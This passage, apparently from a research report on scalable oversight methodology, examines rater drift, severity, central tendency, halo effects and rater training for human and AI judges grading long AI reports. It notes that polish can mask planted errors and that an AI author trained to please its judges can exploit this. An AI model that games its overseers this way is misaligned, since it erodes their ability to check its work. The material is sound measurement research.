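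Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, simulated this problem under 78,750 combinations of conditions. The paired t-test kept false alarms under control when the regraded sample matched the original distribution of grades, but it often gave far too many when the sample had equal numbers at each grade. Equal numbers do ensure enough examples of the rare grades, which is partly why the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the main American survey of pupils' attainment, uses a mixture of the two designs.

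Their solution requires a second grade from the original occasion. For example, among works that first received a 4, the analyst compares the second grades from that occasion with the new grades of similar works. Both sets should fall back towards the average by the same amount, so any remaining difference suggests drift. The analyst repeats this for each grade and combines the results, weighting each grade by how common it was. Donoghue and Sgammato found that this version gave false alarms about 2% of the time regardless of the sampling design and detected real changes in 79% of cases on average.

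An AI judge can easily grade the same work twice. If the experimenter picks anchors by the old model's grades, the old model should grade them again, and the second grades should be the baseline. Choosing anchors by expert grades makes this regrading unnecessary, because the old model's random errors then don't affect which works are chosen.

### Anchors for long AI work

Expert grades for long reports are expensive, but an oversight experiment usually needs them anyway as the standard for assessing its judges. The judges' time may be the tighter limit. With the essay study's variances, four anchor reports would measure one judge's severity with a standard error of √(5,348/4), or 37 points, compared with a spread of 64 between judges. That is precise enough to be useful, but a judge who can read only five reports would have one left for the experiment. The same reports can be used for both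 the correction and the experiment if the experimenter calculates the correction for each report from the judge's other reports. Otherwise the judge will look more accurate than they are.

In a one-way design, the reports that all the judges grade unaided at the start can also serve as anchors. Reusing an anchor later is harder, because a person who has spent three hours on a report will probably recognise it a month later and remember the grade, which would hide drift. New anchors avoid this, but each replacement set must be linked to the old one, which creates another chain. An AI judge with an empty context doesn't remember earlier grading, although published anchors may end up in its training data. Sunkavalli tested for this by asking the judges to continue essays from their opening words and found no sign of memorisation, but such a test can miss recall that isn't word for word.

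The anchors also have to resemble the reports whose scores they will be used to correct. On two of the four sets of English essays, the AI judges were harsher on good essays than on weak ones, so a single offset would be wrong for both the best and the weakest essays. Severity also varied between the Portuguese and English collections, by as much as 0.84 standard deviations of the human scores for one judge. Anchors from medical reviews may therefore be a poor guide to a judge's severity on software projects. Covering four levels of quality in five subjects would take twenty reports, even with only one for each combination.

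The mix of sound and flawed anchors matters most when judges know less than the experts. Suppose the experts give five sound reports a 7 and five reports with a serious hidden error a 3. A non-specialist who misses the errors gives all ten a 7. The mean offset is then −2, so the correction changes every grade to 5. This lowers the root-mean-square error from 2.8 to 2, but the corrected grades still don't separate sound reports from flawed ones, and the sound reports are now graded two points too low.

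## Central tendency and uneven use of the scale

A mean offset corrects a judge's severity but not the spacing between that judge's grades. Suppose experts and four judges grade the same five reports from 0 to 10.

| Grader | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Severe judge | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Cautious judge | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Generous judge | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
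| Dramatic judge | 1 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 9 |

A one-point offset corrects the severe judge's scores. The cautious judge shows *central tendency*, using a narrow band in the middle of the scale. The generous judge uses a narrow band near the top, which is *range restriction* at one end. The dramatic judge overuses the ends of the scale, which researchers call *extremity*. *Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017) treats central tendency as a special case of range restriction. *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation* (Uto and Ueno, 2020) also counts extremity as range restriction, because a judge who favours the end grades relies on only part of the scale.

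The cautious judge's average is already 5, the same as the experts', so an offset changes nothing. Subtracting three points from the generous judge's grades turns them into the cautious judge's. Linear equating would stretch the cautious judge's grades to 1.8, 5, 5, 5 and 8.2, which puts A and E about where they belong but leaves B, C and D tied. Any formula that takes only the grade as input will give those three the same result, even though the judge may have noticed that D was better than B.

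### Spread and fit

The simplest check for central tendency is the standard deviation of a judge's grades. *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2021) reanalysed grades from the German essay exam scored by 18 specialists. Raters 4 and 18 gave almost the same average grade, 3.72 and 3.81, but their standard deviations were 0.76 and 1.01 on a four-level scale. They were also about equally severe, so a severity analysis alone would have shown little difference between them.

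A narrow spread of grades can also mean that the works were alike. Most of the 15 people who graded the news summaries in Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's data rarely used low grades and often gave 7 out of 7 for accuracy and coherence. Perhaps they couldn't tell good summaries from excellent ones, or perhaps most of the summaries were accurate. It is easier to separate the raters' habits from the quality of the work when everyone grades the same work. In *MAGIC* (2025), a small AI model's grades for practice essays stayed near the middle while human graders used the full range. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites other reports of the same tendency.

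Low infit is another possible sign of central tendency, but Jin and Eckes (2022), in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, found that judges with stronger central tendency can instead have higher infit. They simulated 25 judges with known degrees of central tendency, who graded on four criteria. When two criteria were one logit easier than average and two were one logit harder, infit had a correlation of −.71 with central tendency, as analysts would expect. With differences of 1.5 logits the correlation was −.04, and with two logits it was +.60. A judge with strong central tendency gives middle grades even on a criterion where nearly every work does well, and those grades are far from what the model predicts, which raises infit. Criteria for AI reports could easily differ this much in difficulty, since a report is much more likely to be clearly written than free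 of errors.

A better index is the correlation between the model's expected grade and the *residual*, which is the actual grade minus the expected one. If the expected grades are the experts' grades in the table, the cautious judge's residuals are +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2, and the correlation is −.99. In the simulations, this index tracked central tendency closely regardless of the spread of the criteria.

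A judge who grades at random can be mistaken for one who favours the middle, because both overrate weak works and underrate strong ones, and so both get a negative correlation. Jin and Eckes's simulations couldn't expose this weakness because their simulated judges differed in severity and central tendency but not in random error. One rule that Eckes and Jin describe flags a judge only when the correlation is below −.30 and infit is at most 1.40. The limit on infit presumably screens out erratic judges.

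### What the thresholds show

The basic Rasch model uses the same thresholds for every judge. Estimating separate thresholds for each judge shows which grades that judge favours, but the direction is easy to get wrong.

Take a scale with grades 0, 1 and 2 and thresholds at −*t* and *t*. Let *q* be the quality of the work after allowing for the criterion's difficulty and the judge's severity. The three grades then have weights 1, e^(q+t) and e^(2q), so the probability of the middle grade is

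P(1) = 1 / [1 + e^(−t)(e^q + e^(−q))]

A larger *t* makes e^(−t) smaller, which raises this probability for works of every quality. The table compares thresholds of −2 and 2 with thresholds of −0.5 and 0.5.

| Quality *q* | P(1), wide thresholds | P(1), narrow thresholds | Average grade, wide | Average grade, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | .61 | .26 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| 0 | .79 | .45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
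| 1.5 | .61 | .26 | 1.35 | 1.67 |

Wide thresholds therefore mean central tendency. They cut the difference between the weak work and the strong one from 1.34 points to 0.70.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish are inconsistent about how central tendency appears in a rater's thresholds. They write that raters who avoid high and low grades have closely spaced thresholds, but then treat a large standard deviation of the thresholds as the sign of central tendency. The large standard deviation is the correct sign. They use it to identify Rater 10, who graded the summaries and whose thresholds were unusually far apart. Rater 10 was also one of only three raters whose grades weren't clustered near 7. When most of a panel gives top marks, a rater who uses the middle grades for good reason may appear to show central tendency.

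The standard deviation also does not show which grade the judge overuses. In one of Uto and Ueno's examples, a judge on a five-point scale has thresholds at −2, −1, 1 and 1.5. The widest gap is around grade 3, so the judge favours that grade. A wide gap around grade 4 would instead suggest range restriction towards the top.

### A parameter for central tendency

Jin and Eckes recommend a model that Jin and Wang proposed in 2018, which measures central tendency directly:

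log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − ωτₖ

The new parameter ω stretches or shrinks the judge's thresholds. If the shared thresholds are −1 and 1, a judge with ω = 2 has thresholds of −2 and 2, and a judge with ω = 0.5 has −0.5 and 0.5. The model therefore adjusts scores for central tendency as well as severity. Jin and Eckes report that in two German exams this adjustment moved examinees by an average of about five ranks in writing and three in speaking.

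Among the 18 German specialists, ω ranged from 0.69 to 1.44. The most lenient specialist had the highest value and gave nearly all 4s and 5s on the scale from 2 to 5. That looks more like range restriction at the top than central tendency. Because ω multiplies all the thresholds by the same number, it can't represent a judge who merges grades at only one end.

Eckes and Jin also set the panel's average ω to 1. A panel of equally cautious non-specialists would therefore look normal. An experimenter could fix this by setting the experts' ω to 1, if the experts have graded some of the same reports. Small samples are a harder problem. The simulated judges gave at least 80 grades each, while a person who grades eight long reports on four criteria gives only 32.

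### Generous to weak essays, harsh on strong ones?

Sunkavalli found what looks like severe compression in AI judges' scores. When he sorted the Portuguese essays by human score, the judges graded the lowest-scored fifth an average of 62 points above the human scores and the highest-scored fifth an average of 216 points below them, on a scale of 0 to 1,000.

*Regression to the mean* can produce this pattern even with a perfect judge. Suppose an essay deserves 500, but its human grader was unusually harsh that day and gave it 400. The low grade makes the essay more likely to fall in the weakest fifth, where a judge who correctly gives it 500 will seem 100 points too generous. The reverse happens in the strongest fifth.

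The English essays allowed a better test because two trained people had graded each one independently. Sunkavalli sorted the essays by the first person's grade and then compared the AI judges' grades with the second person's. An essay that the first person happened to grade too low is no more likely than any other to be graded too low by the second, so the sorting no longer biases the comparison.

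All 11 judges still showed compression on two of the four essay sets, with a median slope of 14% of the score range on one and 27% on the other. The judges were harsher than the humans on all four sets, so compression here means that they were less harsh on weak essays. Compression was absent on the third set and reversed on the fourth, a set of long narratives, with a median slope of 8% of the range. Sunkavalli therefore treats the Portuguese figures as upper bounds.

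The test rules out regression to the mean, but it doesn't show why the judges compressed their grades. Judges would produce this result if they avoided the ends of the scale or if they couldn't see what makes the best essays good. The reversal is a reason not to assume that AI judges will compress their grades for long AI reports.

### Severity at one boundary, and discrimination

A judge can also be strict at one step of the scale and lenient at another. Suppose grades run from 0 to 3, 2 or higher is a pass, and the panel's thresholds are −1, 0 and 1. One judge has thresholds of −1.5, 0.6 and 0.9. Both sets average zero, so this judge's overall severity is the same as the panel's. But a work with *q* = 0.5 would pass 68% of the time with the panel's thresholds and only 57% with this judge's.

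*When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings*, a paper from the American Educational Research Association's April 2026 meeting, adds a term to the rating model for each pairing of judge and threshold. In simulations and real essay grades, differences in judges' severity at individual thresholds affected who passed. Leaving these differences out of the model also biased the estimates of overall severity. In an experiment that tests whether a report meets an employer's standard, the judge's severity at that boundary matters more than their average severity.

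None of these models has a separate parameter for discrimination. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a *graded response model*, which does:

P(grade ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp[−α(θ − βₖ)])

The βₖ are ordered thresholds and α is discrimination. A judge with a high α and widely spaced thresholds can tell works apart but gives the highest and lowest grades only in extreme cases. When α is low, the grades depend only weakly on quality.

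Choi and colleagues applied the model to seven AI judges of short text and images, giving each judge four versions of every prompt. They estimated quality from the judge's own grades, so a high α shows that the prompt versions agree with one another, but a judge that made the same mistake every time could still have a high α. They also warn against comparing thresholds across judges. If a judge with a five-point scale gives only 3, 4 or 5, the data can determine just two of its four thresholds.

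For the naturalness of chatbot dialogue, moving from a three-point to a five-point scale raised the reliability of the judges' quality estimates from .57–.87 to .91–.95. Moving to seven points brought no consistent further gain. The extra points seem to have let judges record distinctions that the three-point scale merged, though this kind of reliability doesn't show that the distinctions were correct.

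### Caution or habit?

Most of this research concerns trained examiners, who understand the essays they grade. Non-specialists in an oversight experiment have a better reason to grade toward the middle. Suppose reports average 5 and a non-specialist's first impression of one is 9. If half of the variation in these impressions is error, the best estimate of the report's quality is 7, so 7 is a sensible grade. Instructing non-specialists to use the whole scale would make their grades less accurate.

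Recording confidence separately could help distinguish this caution from a habit. Judges might give each report a grade and the probability that an expert's grade would fall within a point of it. Middle grades with low confidence suggest uncertainty. If a judge confidently gives middle grades to reports that experts consider excellent or terrible, habit becomes more likely, especially when the judge knows the subject well. This proposal still needs testing on long AI work. Stated confidence also has its own biases. For example, the freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers became more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones.

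The distinction matters for comparing protocols because good assistance may reduce uncertainty without changing the average grade. If an AI critique led the cautious judge to match the experts exactly, the average would stay at 5, and an experimenter who compared only averages would conclude that the critique did nothing. But the slope of the judge's grades against the experts' would rise from 0.3 to 1.

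## Halo effects across scoring criteria

An overall grade doesn't show what a judge noticed, so experimenters often ask for separate scores on criteria such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. If an AI critique helps judges find errors, the accuracy scores of flawed reports should fall while their clarity scores stay the same. This comparison works only if judges assess the criteria separately.

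In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike argued that raters often don't judge separate qualities independently. Army officers had rated their subordinates on physique, intelligence, leadership and character, and Thorndike found the ratings too highly and too evenly correlated to be believable. The officers seemed to form a general opinion of each man and let it influence every rating. Thorndike called this a halo.

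### True and illusory halo

Thorndike's argument depended on an assumption about how strongly the officers' real qualities were related, and detecting halo in scores for reports requires a similar assumption. Someone who reasons carefully often organises the material carefully too, so accuracy and clarity would correlate even if every judge were perfect. Psychologists call this real correlation *true halo*. *Illusory halo*, which Eckes lists among the standard rater effects, is the extra correlation that the judge adds.

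A high correlation between criterion scores could come from a halo effect or from a real association between the qualities being scored. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) point out in *The Halo Effect* that a correlation can arise even when a judge's standards have little to do with anyone else's. A football player might like hearty men and admire brawn, while a drama student might like wit and admire a lean look. If heartiness tends to go with brawn and wit with leanness, each student's ratings of likability and looks will correlate, even though neither rating influenced the other.

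In *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993), Kevin Murphy and colleagues proposed that applied researchers stop using halo indices as outcome measures, because nobody had managed to separate true from illusory halo and the harm from halo was often unclear. One of the experiments behind this debate, *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, showed people sets of videotapes that differed widely in how strongly the qualities being rated were actually related. The correlations between the ratings changed reliably only when the differences between sets were extreme.

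A low correlation doesn't rule out halo either. Suppose the true scores for accuracy and clarity each have a variance of 1 and correlate at .6. A judge adds the same general impression to both scores, and this impression has a variance of 0.2 and is unrelated to quality. Each score also contains independent error with a variance of 1. The judge's scores will correlate at (0.6 + 0.2)/(1 + 0.2 + 1) = .36, below the true .6. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* offers this kind of explanation for studies in which judges appeared to show negative halo, meaning that their scores correlated less than the true scores did.

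Halo is also hard to treat as a fixed property of a judge, as one might treat severity. Murphy and Anhalt (1992), in *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater*, found that a judge's halo on one set of performances hardly predicted the same judge's halo on another, with stability coefficients of about .20. So an experimenter can't measure a judge's halo on a few anchor reports and subtract it from the rest.

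### Correlating the residuals

Researchers usually remove true halo by fitting a many-facet Rasch model and correlating each judge's residuals (the actual grades minus the expected ones) across criteria.

Suppose the model expects a judge to give report A 5 for accuracy and 6 for clarity, and report B 7 and 8. The judge actually gives A 7 and 8, and B 5 and 6. The residuals are +2 on both criteria for A and −2 on both for B, so they are perfectly correlated. The judge seems to have liked A and disliked B overall. With five criteria, the analyst averages the residual correlations across all ten pairs.

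In Sunkavalli's Portuguese essay data, the average correlation between a judge's five competency scores ranged from .48 to .79 before this adjustment and from .15 to .49 after it. Much of the raw correlation therefore came from views of the essays that the panel shared.

The judges' shared view of a report may itself contain halo. If polish raises every judge's scores for a report by the same amount, the model estimates a higher quality for that report. The expected grades rise with the actual ones, so the residuals don't change. The method can detect only the part of a general impression that is specific to one judge. A panel of non-specialists who were all swayed by the same fluent prose could have residual correlations near zero.

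The method can also find halo where there is none. The model gives each report a single quality value, so it can't fit a report with excellent prose and poor evidence. A judge who correctly scores that report high on both clarity and organisation will have positive residuals on both.

### A comparison that reversed

Sunkavalli planned to compare the AI judges' residual correlations on the Portuguese essays with those of trained humans on English essay sets 7 and 8. The AI judges' average was .264. The human pairs' correlations differed greatly between the two sets, and the pooled figure was .148. The difference of .116 was just over the .10 minimum set in the plan.

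But the human and AI judges had scored different essays, in different languages, on different criteria. After an outside reviewer pointed this out, Sunkavalli had eleven AI judges score the English essays on the same traits as the humans. When the human and AI scores were analyzed together, with one model for each set of essays, the result reversed.

| Comparison | AI judges | Trained humans |
|---|---|---|
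| Planned, different essays | .15 to .49 | .00 to .07 (set 7), .26 (set 8) |
| Same essays, set 7 | .07 to .36 | .36 and .47 |
| Same essays, set 8 | .27 to .58 | .53 and .59 |

The human grades hadn't changed, but their residual correlations rose because the model now included AI judges. Simple arithmetic suggests why. Suppose *H* is the two humans' shared impression of an essay and *A* is the eleven AI judges' shared impression. If all thirteen count equally, the estimated quality will be close to (11*A* + 2*H*)/13. On every trait, each human's residual then contains 11/13 of the gap between *H* and *A*, while each AI judge's contains only 2/13. Measured as variance, the gap adds about 30 times as much apparent halo to the humans as to the AI judges, even if the humans were right about the essay.

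The Portuguese data fit this explanation. They include one set of human scores and twelve AI judges, and the human scores had a residual correlation of .48, higher than that of eleven of the AI judges. The opposite happens when the model is fitted to only the two humans, because it absorbs whatever they share. Neither comparison is therefore fair. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved until someone runs a preplanned comparison on the same essays, and acknowledges that if the original hypothesis had failed, that might not have prompted a second check.

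In a further test of whether separate scoring reduces the halo effect, six of the cheaper models rescored 125 Portuguese essays, with a separate call for each of the five competencies. The median residual correlation fell from .31 to .16, and the correlation fell for five of the six models. This is encouraging, but separate calls also give each score its own random variation. If that doubled the variance of the residuals, the correlation would halve even if the general impression influenced the scores as much as before. Reporting the covariance of the residuals as well would show how much the halo effect had shrunk.

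### Do the criterion scores say anything different?

Even when judges score each criterion separately, their scores may reflect overall quality rather than the individual criteria. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026) tested this with 140 English essays, nearly all by Asian learners. The reference scores came from 12 trained raters, selected from 80 for consistency, and were adjusted for rater severity. Three AI models each scored the essays on ten criteria, using a separate prompt for each criterion. The models also gave each essay a single overall score, and the researchers checked how well it matched the reference score on each criterion.

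| Correlation with the reference for the criterion | Complexity | Logicality | Willingness to communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, asked for the criterion | .848 | .810 | .340 |
| GPT-4.1, asked for an overall score | .927 | .921 | .910 |
| One human, asked for the criterion | .737 | .723 | .696 |
| One human, asked for an overall score | .763 | .762 | .750 |

GPT-4.1 predicted the experts' logicality scores better when the prompt didn't mention logicality. Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 likewise predicted willingness to communicate better when the prompt didn't mention it, but they did slightly better on complexity and logicality when asked to score them. So a high correlation with experts on a criterion is poor evidence that a judge has assessed that criterion.

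The reference scores may also contain a halo effect, because the human raters scored each essay as a whole before turning to the criteria. Their average overall scores correlated at .976 to .993 with their average scores on these three criteria. Averaging across twelve raters removes individual quirks but not a halo they share. An AI judge that distinguished willingness to communicate from good English could therefore appear inaccurate when compared with these scores.

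Bannò and colleagues suggest looking at each essay's profile instead. They put all the criteria on a common scale, subtract the essay's average, and call a criterion a weakness if it falls at least one standard deviation below that average. Subtracting the average removes the effect of any impression that raises all the scores equally. On a measure of how well judges identified the weaknesses in the reference profiles, GPT-4.1 scored 33.7, a single human 31.4 and random guessing about 12. For strengths, Llama scored 35.6 and the human 34.6. These averages hardly support the paper's conclusion that AI models tend to be better at finding weaknesses and humans at finding strengths, since two of the three models were worse than the human on weaknesses and one model beat the human on strengths. Two humans averaged together scored higher than every model on both.

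AI judges of chatbot answers show an even more extreme pattern. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examines Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Four AI judges compared models' answers with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The rank correlation between criteria was above .93 for most pairs, even though the judges had instructions not to mix criteria.

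Feuer and colleagues interpret this as a failure to distinguish the criteria. Some of it is probably true halo. The models under comparison ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022 that would do badly on nearly anything. The instructions also told the judges that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness, which ties those two scores together. When the judges scored criteria in isolation, the scores changed a lot but the ranking of the models largely didn't. So asking for all the scores at once didn't create the ranking, but we would also expect a stable ranking if the better models were better at everything.

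The five criterion scores explained about 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's overall verdicts, but only around 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. Over 13% of DeepSeek's judgments were unreadable and counted as ties, which may partly explain the gap. A judge can give nearly identical scores on every criterion and still base the overall grade on something else.

### Varying polish and correctness separately

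Correlations leave these questions open because the experimenter doesn't control what the judges see. Nisbett and Wilson did control it. They filmed two interviews with the same Belgian teacher, who was warm in one and cold in the other, and showed one version to each of 118 students. Most of those who saw the warm version found his physical appearance appealing, and most who saw the cold one found it irritating. To check that he hadn't simply smiled more in the warm version, they played the films without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both. (The silent films couldn't rule out a change in his accent, which the first group had also rated.)

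Most of the students denied that how much they liked the teacher had affected their other ratings. Those who saw the cold version believed instead that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. Asking judges whether polish influenced their accuracy scores is therefore unlikely to reveal a halo effect.

An oversight experiment can use the same logic with four versions of each report. Suppose judges give these average scores out of 10.

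| Version | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Polished, sound | 8 | 8 |
| Polished, planted error | 7 | 8 |
| Rough, sound | 6 | 4 |
| Rough, planted error | 3 | 4 |

Polish shouldn't change the accuracy scores, but here it raises them by 2 points for sound reports and 4 for flawed ones. The error lowers the accuracy score by 3 points in a rough report but only 1 in a polished one, so polish also reduces the penalty for errors. The error doesn't change the clarity scores, so there is no halo from accuracy to clarity. If the accuracy scores had been 8, 7, 8 and 7, the judges would show no halo from polish, but they would be poor at detecting or penalising the error. These problems need different remedies, but a correlation between the two criteria couldn't distinguish them.

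Each judge can read four different reports, one in each version, so that no judge reads the same report twice. Which report appears in which version can rotate between judges. The experimenter can then run the whole design with and without an AI critique to find out whether the critique weakens the effect of polish.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. Seven AI judges assessed whether short scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits changed only the wording, length or format, while others changed the claim itself, and human annotators confirmed the direction of those changes. With the cut-off set so that harmless edits rarely changed the verdict, it stayed the same after 94.5% of them but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim.

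These judges mostly kept the same verdict when only the wording changed, but they also missed most changes in substance. A judge that gave every claim the same verdict would pass a test that varies only polish, so the test must vary substance too. The experiment asked for one verdict on each single claim, so it doesn't show how accuracy and clarity scores would change in a long report.

Polishing a text can also change its claims. Editors often delete words like "may", which makes a claim more confident. The judges noticed increases in confidence 12 percentage points less often than they noticed claims being broadened to cover more situations. A claim was broadened, for example, when a method was said to work "in all basins" instead of one. Experts should therefore compare the claims in the polished and rough versions before anyone grades them, just as Nisbett and Wilson checked their films.

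Planting an error that affects only one criterion is also difficult. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) had an AI model rewrite 26 good exam answers into 104 flawed versions, each meant to be worse on one criterion. Two trained raters, told that only one criterion had been degraded, identified it every time. The intended flaw was therefore recognisable, but the rewriting may have changed other things too, and Huang, Wang and Hsieh warn that grammar and spelling errors affect each other.

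The researchers used these pairs to study the internal activity of 25 small language models. For each criterion, they found the pattern of activity that separated the good answers from the flawed ones, then added it while the model graded a flawed answer. If a model judged each criterion separately, adding the grammar pattern should raise the grade of an answer with bad grammar more than adding the vocabulary pattern. Across all the criteria, the matching pattern did raise grades more, but the difference was only about 2% of its own effect. The patterns for different criteria seemed to act mostly as a single control for general quality. The models hadn't been trained to follow instructions, most agreed poorly with human graders, and the experiment measured only overall grades, so current AI judges may well behave differently.

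A non-specialist who can't check a claim may reasonably guess that a well-written report is more likely to be right, if that has usually been true. A polish effect therefore doesn't always mean that a judge is careless. But the guess becomes unsafe when developers have trained the AI author to please its judges.

### Separate scores without separate readings

An AI judge can usually score five criteria separately, processing the report once for each. A person who takes three hours to read the report would need fifteen hours to do the same, and would already have formed a general impression by the second reading.

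Assigning each criterion to a different judge can make the differences between a report's scores more or less accurate, depending on how halo works. If a judge who likes a report adds a point to every score, the difference between that judge's accuracy and clarity scores is still correct. Using two judges would make the difference noisier, because their general impressions and severity may differ. But if halo pulls a judge's scores together, a report that deserves 8 for clarity and 4 for accuracy might get 7 and 5, which understates the gap. A separate accuracy judge could help in this case, though the report's polished prose could still influence that judge's score.

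An easier change is to have judges score accuracy before clarity and give the overall grade last, the reverse of the order used by the raters of the learners' essays. This requires no extra reading, but it needs testing on long reports.

Another option is to extract the claims from a report and have someone check them as a plain list. This removes the polish, but it also removes the argument that connects the claims. In GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment, for example, the blank answers were real, and only the conclusion drawn from them was wrong. A person checking isolated claims could easily mark the claim about the blanks as correct and miss the error in the reasoning.

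## Rater training and calibration sessions

Statistical corrections adjust grades after judges have given them, so they can't make a judge notice a misreported trial. Training is meant to improve the grading itself. Examination programmes usually train judges in *calibration sessions*, where the judges practise on works with known grades until they apply the scale in much the same way.

### From rubric to hidden checks

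Palermo (2022), in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, describes a large modern programme, which graded short written answers from an English test that about 1.7 million American pupils took in 2017. Its judges went through these steps:

1. They studied a rubric that defined each grade from 0 to 2.
2. A trainer, in person or on video, took them through benchmark answers that illustrated each grade.
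3. They graded practice sets and received feedback.
4. To qualify, they had to match the experts' grades on at least 7 of 10 answers, with two sets to try. A grade two points out failed the set automatically.
5. Once the real grading began, 5% of the answers were ones that experts had already graded, and the judges couldn't tell which. For 15% of answers, a second judge gave an independent grade.
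6. Supervisors used these checks to decide whose grades to audit, and gave those judges feedback.

Other programmes add a group discussion after the practice grading, and many retrain or remove judges who keep missing the standard.

In Palermo's programme, 1,329 judges gave 644,670 grades to the hidden answers. On average, a judge was off by one point on about one answer in seven. Differences between judges accounted for only 3% of the variation in accuracy, while differences between answers accounted for 22%. The judges were therefore close to interchangeable, though there was no untrained group for comparison.

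In July 1993 the New Standards Project, a partnership of American states and school districts that was building a shared examination, brought about 150 people to Snowbird, Utah, to grade mathematics tasks, some of which had taken pupils up to three hours. *Generalizability of New Standards Project 1993 Pilot Study Tasks in Mathematics* (Linn, Burton and colleagues, 1995) reports that most were teachers or curriculum supervisors, but more than half had never graded open-ended answers in a standardised way. After training, each had to match the benchmark on 16 of 20 answers, and 94% qualified. On all but one of the long tasks, two judges gave exactly the same grade on a four-point scale 60% to 75% of the time.

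If the judges were equally accurate and each had one attempt, the 94% pass rate means that each matched the benchmark about 89% of the time. Two such judges, making independent errors, should agree on at least 79% of answers, which is higher than the observed 60% to 75%. The test answers may have been clearer than the ordinary ones, or the rule for a match may have been looser than exact agreement. In either case, passing such a test is weak evidence that a judge can handle borderline work.

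Weak judges can also pass short tests by chance. Under Palermo's seven-out-of-ten rule, a judge who matches the experts only 60% of the time in the long run has a 62% chance of passing at least one of the two sets, ignoring the automatic failures. A judge who matches them 80% of the time has a 99% chance. If judges had one attempt and needed 16 out of 20, the weaker judge would pass only 5% of the time, but the better one would fail more than a third of the time.

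In Palermo's data, judges who had made a two-point error while qualifying were later only 0.02 points further from the experts' grades on average. This understates how useful the qualifying test is, because the people who failed it never graded anything. Scoring experience, education and current work as a teacher didn't predict accuracy.

### Severity after training

In *Measuring the Impact of Judge Severity on Examination Scores*, Lunz, Wright and Linacre (1990) studied 18 judges in a certification exam on preparing tissue slides. The judges spent three hours reviewing what to expect of each slide, agreed on the criteria, and then graded for two days. Their severities still ranged from −1.19 to 1.08 logits, and estimation error explained only about 5% of the variation.

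The severity estimates were least precise for the most severe and most lenient judges. But even among judges with standard errors of 0.10 or less, severity varied by 1.25 logits, which changes the odds of receiving the higher of two adjacent grades by a factor of 3.5. The judges were self-consistent, with infit between 0.6 and 1.3. Nobody measured their severity before the session, so the training may have narrowed a wider spread.

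Cushing Weigle (1998), in *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, measured judges before and after training. Eight experienced and eight inexperienced judges graded overlapping sets of essays from an English placement exam at UCLA. Before training, the inexperienced judges tended to be harsher and less consistent. Training narrowed the gap between the groups and made most judges more consistent, but significant differences in severity remained. The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

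Eckes cites other studies in which differences in rater severity remained after training, including one in which they lasted three years. Lunz and colleagues, like McNamara, preferred correcting for these differences to trying to eliminate them through training.

In these studies, "consistent" means only that a judge's grades fit the Rasch model, so a judge who never checks citations could be perfectly consistent. Training can also improve *agreement* (whether judges give the same grades as each other) or *accuracy* (whether they give the grades experts would). Improving one of the three may not improve the others.

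### Teaching a shared standard

Most controlled experiments on rater training come from workplace psychology, where raters score employees. Early courses told raters to avoid halo and leniency. This reduced the errors but did little to improve accuracy, probably because raters who have learned to avoid giving similar scores will spread them out even when an employee's qualities are similar.

In 1981 Bernardin and Buckley proposed *frame-of-reference training*. The trainer defines each criterion and describes weak, average and strong performance on it. Trainees then grade an example and compare their grades, and the trainer explains what the grades should have been and why. A session may take less than an hour.

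Woehr and Huffcutt's meta-analysis, *Rater training for performance appraisal* (1994), compared how four kinds of training, including error training and frame-of-reference training, affect halo, leniency, rating accuracy, and observational accuracy. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr, and colleagues, 2012) updated that meta-analysis with more than four times as many studies and confirmed that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate.

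The gain from training depended on how researchers defined accuracy. It was among the largest for Borman's differential accuracy, which correlates a judge's ratings with the experts' across the people being rated, separately for each criterion. Like any correlation, this index reflects how well the judge distinguishes better from worse performance, but not how severe the judge is. If this carries over to grading reports, training would help judges tell good work from bad, which a statistical offset can't do, and the offset would remove the severity that remains after training.

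These sessions have several parts, and not all of them seem to raise accuracy. *Rater training* (2017) tested the parts separately, with a more demanding control group than earlier studies had used. Repeated practice made judges more accurate, and feedback on the practice grades increased the benefit. Teaching the standard made judges agree more with one another but didn't make them more accurate than the control group. An experimenter who measured only agreement would have mistaken this teaching for the part that improved accuracy.

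Training may also do less for people who already have firm standards. Maniar, in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or none and had them assess trainees' suturing and knot-tying. The training had no significant effect. With so few surgeons, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, but it gives experimenters reason not to assume that an hour of training will align specialists. *The Impact of Operational Scoring Experience and Additional Mentored Training* (2020) notes that most of the evidence comes from experiments on short-term effects, so we know little about how long the benefits last.

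### Agreement at the expense of dissent

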